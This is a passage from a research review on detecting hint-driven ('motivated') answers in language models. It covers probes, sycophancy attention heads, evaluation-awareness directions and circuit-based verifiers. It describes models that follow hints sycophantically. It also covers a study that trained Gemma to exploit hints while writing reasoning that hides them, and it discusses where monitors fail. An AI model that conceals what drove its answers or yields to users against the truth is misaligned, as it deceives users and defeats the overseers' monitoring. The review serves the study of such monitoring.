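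$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a)\,\log_2 \hat{p}(a),$$

where $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of samples that gave answer $a$. If all samples agree, $H$ is 0. An even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and an even split among four gives 2. The researchers then let the model answer, suggested a new wrong option, and asked whether it wanted to switch.

On average, models switched 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often when their samples had disagreed, depending on the question set. Llama-3.3-70B's switching rate on economics rose from 7.0% when its samples had agreed to 77.2% when they had disagreed. Olmo-3.1-32B showed almost no difference on some sets. Models still switched in 10.1% to 29.0% of cases on average when all their samples had agreed, so doubt is only part of the cause.

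These rates allow a rough estimate of how well a detector could do from doubt alone. A detector that used only whether all the samples agreed would separate switches from refusals to switch with an AUC of about 0.65 for Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-3.2-24B on economics, and a lower AUC for every other combination of model and question set. A finer measure of doubt would raise these values, and hints that come with the question may work differently from a suggestion after the answer. The estimate suggests that doubt could account for the weakest of Mirtaheri and Belkin's results from before the reasoning, but perhaps not for the strongest.

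A signal of doubt can also help find hidden influences. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used a probe trained only to predict whether a forecasting model's answer was correct. The researchers removed articles from the prompt or inserted distracting material, then compared the results with the original run. Changes in the probe's reading correlated at 0.565 with changes in the forecast, while changes in the reasoning text correlated at only 0.215. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, and the probe's reading moved in the right direction in 78.5% of them. However, this method requires comparing two runs, and a detector in ordinary use would have only one.

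#### The missing control

The most direct control would combine the two approaches. Researchers would sample many answers to each plain question, as Guo and colleagues did, and calculate how well the entropy of those answers alone predicts motivated cases. They would then test the probe among questions with similar entropy. An AUC near 0.5 would mean the probe was only detecting the model's uncertainty, while an AUC well above 0.5 would mean it was also using something else.

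Mirtaheri and Belkin did not run this control or any other for uncertainty. Their data would allow a related test that compares motivated and aligned cases only within the same question, because every question appears with a hint for each option. The model's uncertainty about the question without a hint is then the same in both cases, so a probe that detects only that uncertainty would score 0.5. A probe could still score above 0.5 by detecting that the model becomes more confident when the hint agrees with its own answer. That would be a legitimate success, because this agreement is what separates aligned cases from motivated ones.

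Angdembay and colleagues came closest to running the full control. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B maths problems. When a model got one wrong, they asked it again with a user suggesting the right answer. They kept the responses that switched to this answer without mentioning the suggestion and compared them with correct responses to plain prompts. They also trained probes on the question alone and a classifier on the text of the reasoning.

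| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the completed reasoning | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Classifier trained on the text | 0.611 | 0.751 |

The figures are AUCs. The question alone accounts for more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing in Llama and about half in Qwen. One group of responses comes from problems the model had failed and the other from problems it had solved, so difficulty was bound to help distinguish them. The probe on the reasoning still beats the better of the two baselines by 0.11 in Llama and 0.08 in Qwen, so it seems to use some additional signal.

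A second test supports this for Llama. Angdembay and colleagues applied the same probes to the wrong answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The probe trained on hinted reasoning had an average AUC of 0.616 across layers, while the one trained on questions alone scored 0.413, so difficulty can't explain why the first probe transferred. But in Qwen, the probe trained on maths problems did not transfer (0.484).

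Neither test is conclusive for Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes. The comparison group saw no hints, whereas aligned cases include them, and all the hints were correct. A probe on the question alone also measures the question's apparent difficulty for the model, which may differ from the model's uncertainty after the hint.

The experiment exposed a problem with the labels. Angdembay and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, and when they asked the failed problems once more without a hint, the model solved 59% of them. Many of the switches they attribute to the hint could therefore have happened without it. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoid random sampling, but a change of wording can still change the model's answer when the decision is close, and they would label the result as motivated. Sampling answers many times with and without the hint would measure how much it raised the chance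 of the hinted answer, and researchers could train a probe to predict that instead of a yes-or-no label.

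## What the circuits show about the signals that probes read

Better labels would give a probe a clearer target but wouldn't show which information in the activations it responds to. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features have any causal role. The circuit studies can narrow this down because they show when different kinds of information about a hint reach different layers and tokens.

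### Four properties of a signal

A signal is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The model uses the signal if changing it changes the answer. The signal is specific to hint-following if it differs between cases where the hint changed the answer and cases where it didn't. It transfers if it keeps its meaning on new prompts, such as prompts with a different kind of hint. Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the next.

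A signal that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer. Probes could recover the hinted letter from Qwen and Gemma even when the models had rejected the hint.

A signal that the model uses to follow hints may not be specific to hint-following. Answer retrieval heads carry the hinted letter to the output, so disrupting them would interfere with hint-following. But they carry the correct letter in the same way when there is no hint.

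Even a specific signal may not transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe for factual sycophancy worked much worse on matters of opinion. A probe that detects when a stated opinion has changed the answer could also miss the effect of "Are you sure?", because that question acts largely through other attention heads.

A probe can also transfer well between kinds of hint without detecting whether the hint changed the answer. It might instead detect uncertainty about the question, which could look the same under every kind of hint.

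### What a successful probe could be reading

Suppose a hint names option B and the model answers B. The case is motivated if the model would have answered A without the hint, and aligned if it would have answered B anyway. The circuit studies suggest four signals that a probe might detect.

| Signal | Where it should appear | Motivated case | Aligned case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint is present | The hint's own tokens from the early layers, then later tokens that attend to them | Yes | Yes |
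| The opinion on its way to the answer | The last prompt token, from about layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B | Points to B | Points to B |
| The selected option | The token just before the answer letter, from layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B | B | B |
| The suggestion is false | The last prompt token, in the middle layers of some models | Usually yes | Usually no |

A probe cannot separate motivated from aligned cases by the presence of a hint, the content of the opinion or the selected option, because these are the same in both. It could still use the strength of the opinion and selection signals. For example, opinion heads might write a stronger signal when the hint is about to succeed, or the model might select B less confidently when B wasn't its own answer.

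The best candidate for what probes read is a signal that the suggestion is false, because when a hint changes an answer, the original answer was usually correct. Pandey gives some evidence that the heads carrying this signal respond to correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 top heads for sycophancy were also among the top heads for a question-answering task that required judging correctness. Only 5 were shared when the task no longer required that judgment.

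This signal isn't specific to hint-following either. It should also appear when the model notices that the user is wrong and rejects the suggestion. A probe that reads it before the reasoning would therefore confuse motivated cases with resistant ones. The heads also overlap with those involved when a prompt tells the model to lie, ranging from 10 of 40 in Phi-4 to 25 of 34 in Qwen3-8B.

A true hint can also change a model's answer by correcting a mistake, so a case can be motivated even though the suggestion isn't false. Such cases are a small minority if the model usually answers correctly without hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct and misleading hints differently. The signal may also be weakest when the model is unsure of the answer, which is when hints tend to work best.

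#### Before and after the reasoning

Researchers found most of the circuits using prompts that require an immediate answer. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, for example, the model has to retrieve a letter at the last prompt token. But Mirtaheri and Belkin's prompts ask for reasoning first. At the last token before the reasoning, the model is about to write an ordinary word, so the retrieval heads probably have no letter to write yet. A probe at that token is more likely to read the opinion, its apparent falsehood or the model's uncertainty.

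Probes should be able to read the selected option easily at the end of the reasoning, and some of the hint-recovery results may depend on that option. Mirtaheri and Belkin recovered the hinted letter best at layer 20 in Qwen, 28 in Llama and 34 in Gemma. In Llama, that is well after the layers where opinion heads first write the user's opinion. A probe at layer 28 might read the letter the model is about to output instead of the hint, and the two match in motivated and aligned cases but not in resistant ones. This would help explain why recovery was less accurate in Llama, but the two studies looked at different tokens, so the layers may not be comparable.

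All three groups studied Llama-3.1-8B, so a direct test is possible. Researchers could silence either the opinion heads or the heads that register falsehoods, and apply the probes before the reasoning starts. If silencing one set of heads made the probes much less accurate and silencing random heads did not, that would show that the probes depend on information from that set.

A different detector could look for the disagreement between the plain answer and the hinted answer that defines a motivated case. In all three of Mirtaheri and Belkin's formats, the hint comes after the question, so the activations at the question and option tokens are the same as in the plain run. One probe could predict the model's plain answer from these early activations, and another could read the hinted letter. If the probes' outputs differed and the model gave the hinted answer, that would suggest a motivated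 case. This would work only if the early activations contain enough information to predict the plain answer, which is doubtful for problems the model solves by reasoning.

#### Changes after training

Pandey found that retraining can reduce sycophancy without removing the internal signal, so a probe for that signal could flag a model that now behaves well. The probe could also miss an increase in sycophancy. Further training made one version of Mistral-7B 3.6 times as sycophantic, but the ranking of its attention heads for sycophancy matched their ranking for false statements about as closely as before.

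Pandey presents the shared signal as a research tool rather than a monitor ready for use, estimating that a deployed monitor would need an AUC of about 0.9 with few false alarms. Probes trained on sycophancy had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models and 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### How the comparison shapes the direction

A direction for sycophancy depends on which two sets of prompts researchers compare to compute it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that the usual comparison keeps the user's belief in the prompt and forces the model to give an answer that either matches that belief or doesn't. The resulting direction can therefore represent the answer itself as well as sycophancy.

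*THESIS-MoE* instead forces the same answer in both versions and adds the user's belief to only one. At a component $c$, the direction is the average difference over $N$ matched pairs:

$$d_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,c}^{\text{belief}} - h_{i,c}^{\text{no belief}}\right).$$

This removes the difference in answers but leaves the effect of stating a belief. That effect may be useful for steering a model away from the user's influence, but it is less useful for detection because a belief is present in both motivated and aligned cases. Finding a direction for hint-following would require comparing motivated and aligned cases that have the same hinted letter, and then controlling for uncertainty.

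*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared several vectors for replies in which a model gives in. The vector that was most effective and kept the steered replies most coherent came from pairs of replies that included an explicit apology or disagreement, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake." Such wording may help with steering, but a detector based on the same vector might respond to apologies rather than to the change of answer.

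Successful steering with one direction also doesn't show that it is the only direction that works. Aamir and Bin Adil describe work in which vectors for doubtful or scrutinising personas achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a vector made for that purpose, although the two kinds of vector pointed in largely unrelated directions. Joswin and colleagues' hint vectors changed answers when taken from the same question but not when averaged across questions. This also counts against one universal direction, though averaging over different letters may explain part of the result.

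#### The same probe with different wording

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the wording of the comparison matters when probing for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model recognises that it is in a test. Noël kept the task text identical and wrote six framings that presented it as a test and six that presented it as ordinary use. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 directions. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts into tests and real requests.

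In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the choice of framing determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of tests. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was 0.94 with one pair of test and ordinary-use framings, but −0.82 with another pair that changed only the ordinary-use framing. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their results fell within this range.

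Correlations across four models are fragile, but chance differences between test items don't explain the result. When Noël split the items in half, the slopes for the different framings agreed closely between the halves (0.87 after a correction for length). The directions also changed with the framing. Directions from the same pair of framings but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees).

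Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Much more came from how each model responded to each framing, so different framings ranked the models differently. A comparison based on one framing had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise that to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

Noël also varied technical choices that published descriptions often omit, such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging. Across 12 plausible versions of the method, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance. Part of the score came from surface features. The test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so even directions with no information about evaluation could partly separate them.

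These findings don't invalidate Mirtaheri and Belkin's AUCs, because their probes were trained on labelled cases and tested on new questions with the same hint format. The findings cast more doubt on comparisons between models. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes worked less well on Llama than on Qwen and Gemma at the end of the reasoning, but another wording of the expert's opinion might change that order. The same concern applies to Aamir and Bin Adil's finding that a direction for giving in appears only in larger models. Testing several wordings of both the hinted and the plain prompt would show whether such differences come from the models or from the wording.

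### Moving a head's state to another prompt

Researchers often assign an attention head a role after finding that removing it harms the model's performance, that restoring its activation repairs the harm, and that a probe can decode relevant information from it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that pass these tests also carry a signal that works in another prompt. The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

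Quirke first set each head to zero and looked for heads whose removal damaged one kind of task more than the others. Probes on the top five heads identified the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. Quirke then removed selected heads and restored their original activations either while the model processed the prompt or while it produced the answer. Finally, Quirke copied a head's activation from a prompt that required one operation into a matched prompt that required another.

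In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads reduced the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, making a typical correct answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest reduction on any other kind of task was 0.486. For the most important of the five heads, restoring the activation at the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the damage. So far, this head appears to select the operation.

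Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but copying from a control prompt that didn't change the operation raised the corresponding score even more, by 1.338. The head therefore seems to carry general context from the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

None of the heads or groups of heads that Quirke tested in this way cleanly transferred an operation, but the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per kind of task. The test may also miss heads that do carry an operation. A vector known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A failed transfer into a prompt with its own clear instruction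 is therefore weak evidence that the head carries no operation.

The control in this test serves a similar purpose to the label-swapped run in sycophancy research. Opinion heads pass that test, and most of them matter in several formats, but this doesn't show that an activation from one format would work in another. In the closest test, which copied heads' outputs between unrelated trivia questions, opinion heads had only a weak effect.

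A stricter version could copy an opinion head's output from a hinted prompt into a prompt that asks the same question without a hint, in different words but with the options in the same order. As a control, the head's output would be copied from a prompt in which the user names another option. If the head carries a reference to the user's choice that still works in another prompt, only the first copy should make the model more likely to choose that option. The receiving prompt would have no hint because a conflicting opinion there might hide a real effect.

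### Several circuits for one task

Probes trained on one circuit could miss a hint that works through another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give evidence that quite different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In their main task, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

They treated the model as a network of connections and used an optimisation method to find a small subset that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total. Both circuits chose the correct name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of those sizes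 would share about 46.

Further searches produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit needed only three connections, yet the researchers could ban any one of them and still find another good circuit. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid explanations of a behaviour, not the unique mechanism behind it.

This is strong evidence that finding a sufficient circuit doesn't rule out others, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses all of them. The search selects from more than 30,000 connections to make the reduced model succeed, so it may assemble a circuit that contributes little in normal use. The researchers also tested the model with only the connections outside the first circuit. This left about 93% of the second circuit in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance for a choice between two names. The second circuit must therefore depend on some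 of the connections it shares with the first, or on the absence of interference from the rest of the network.

Studies of sycophancy mostly patch or remove heads in an otherwise intact model, so their evidence that those heads affect the answer holds even if the circuit isn't unique. Two studies can therefore find different heads without contradicting each other. A list of important heads is also not a complete list of places to monitor, especially in models such as Mistral and Gemma, where the opinion signal is spread over more heads than in Llama.

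### Detectors built from circuits

A detector can also use features or attribution graphs instead of raw activations. This could make its decisions easier to explain, but the detectors built so far provide little evidence that circuits are better than probes at identifying hint-driven answers.

#### A model trained to hide its use of hints

*Believe it or Not* (Singhal and Kumar, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of hints. Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

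To look for what training had changed, the researchers applied existing cross-layer transcoders, made for the original model, to the trained model. Where the transcoders no longer matched the trained model's activations, training had presumably added new computation. The mismatch was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were also active on every tested prompt in the trained model but on none of them in the original.

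The method takes relatively little compute because it requires no new transcoders, and the original model provides a natural baseline. But it detects changes in the model more readily than it detects answers driven by a hint. A feature that is active on every prompt cannot show which answers depended on a hint. The hint-specific part of the mismatch was also only about a tenth of the total change, so the transcoders could not distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in the format of the replies.

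Singhal and Kumar report that the pattern of mismatch was almost the same for correct and wrong hints (correlation 0.971). They take this as proof of a general mechanism for concealment. A simpler explanation is that most of the mismatch comes from changes in format, which would be the same whether the hint was correct or wrong. Comparing the model with a copy trained on the same format without hints would help distinguish between these explanations.

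#### Graphs of reasoning steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a method for finding wrong reasoning steps. CRV replaces the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B with transcoders and builds an attribution graph for each step. A classifier uses properties of the graph, such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and how densely they connect, to predict whether the step is correct.

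Shen and colleagues developed a method that needs less computation to judge whether a whole chain of thought is faithful. For each sentence, it selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a small graph from these tokens and converts it into a vector. It then compares the sequence of vectors with a sequence based on the model's average activations for each sentence. The method treats a large discrepancy as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

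| Method | Data | Result | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | True-or-false logic expressions | AUC 0.76 | 0.59 |
| CRV | Arithmetic expressions | AUC 0.92 | 0.76 |
| CRV | School maths problems | AUC 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Shen and colleagues | Logic questions | Accuracy 69% | 58% |
| Shen and colleagues | Common misconceptions | Accuracy 78% | 68% |
| Shen and colleagues | Algebra problems | Accuracy 77% | 74% |
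| Shen and colleagues | Hard biology questions | Accuracy 78% | 70% |

CRV found information that the simpler methods missed. Two ordinary probes on each step's average activations had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.56. In one example, Llama multiplied too early while evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). CRV flagged the step, and a multiplication feature was unusually active in the graph. Setting that feature to zero led the model to the correct answer, 147.

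However, CRV would raise too many false alarms for most uses. At a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in school maths. It also transferred poorly between kinds of problem. On school maths, a classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of 0.57, and one trained on logic expressions had 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds of problem restored most of the performance, which suggests that a detector for hints might also need examples of every kind of hint it should catch.

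The amount of computation CRV needs is another obstacle. Its developers describe it as too intensive for practical verification. When Shen and colleagues ran it on their data, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor for two of the four question sets. Their own method used about half as much memory and traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens. It also reduced the running time by 68% and 47% on the two sets that CRV could process.

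The accuracy of Shen and colleagues' method is harder to interpret. The method was trained on reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, but most of the methods it was compared with, including a language model acting as a judge, were not. The comparison includes no ordinary probe or text classifier trained on the same data. Such a baseline matters because the method may have learned to recognise weak arguments or wrong answers, which predicted the human labels fairly well in Angdembay and colleagues' study.

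The discrepancy score depends on the distance between two sequences of vectors. Training adjusts both sequences so that this distance is small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for reasoning labelled unfaithful. Any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to faithfulness, could therefore increase the distance, so the score also isn't a direct measurement of a mismatch between the text and the computation.

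The label for post-hoc reasoning correlated more with differences between the contents of matching sentences (0.58) than with differences in how the sentences connected (0.22). The label for chains whose steps don't properly connect to the question or answer correlated less with content (0.24) than with connections (0.61). The method might therefore help to study motivated reasoning by distinguishing a defence of a hinted answer from other faulty reasoning. Testing this would require paired prompts, with motivated and aligned cases that give the same answer.
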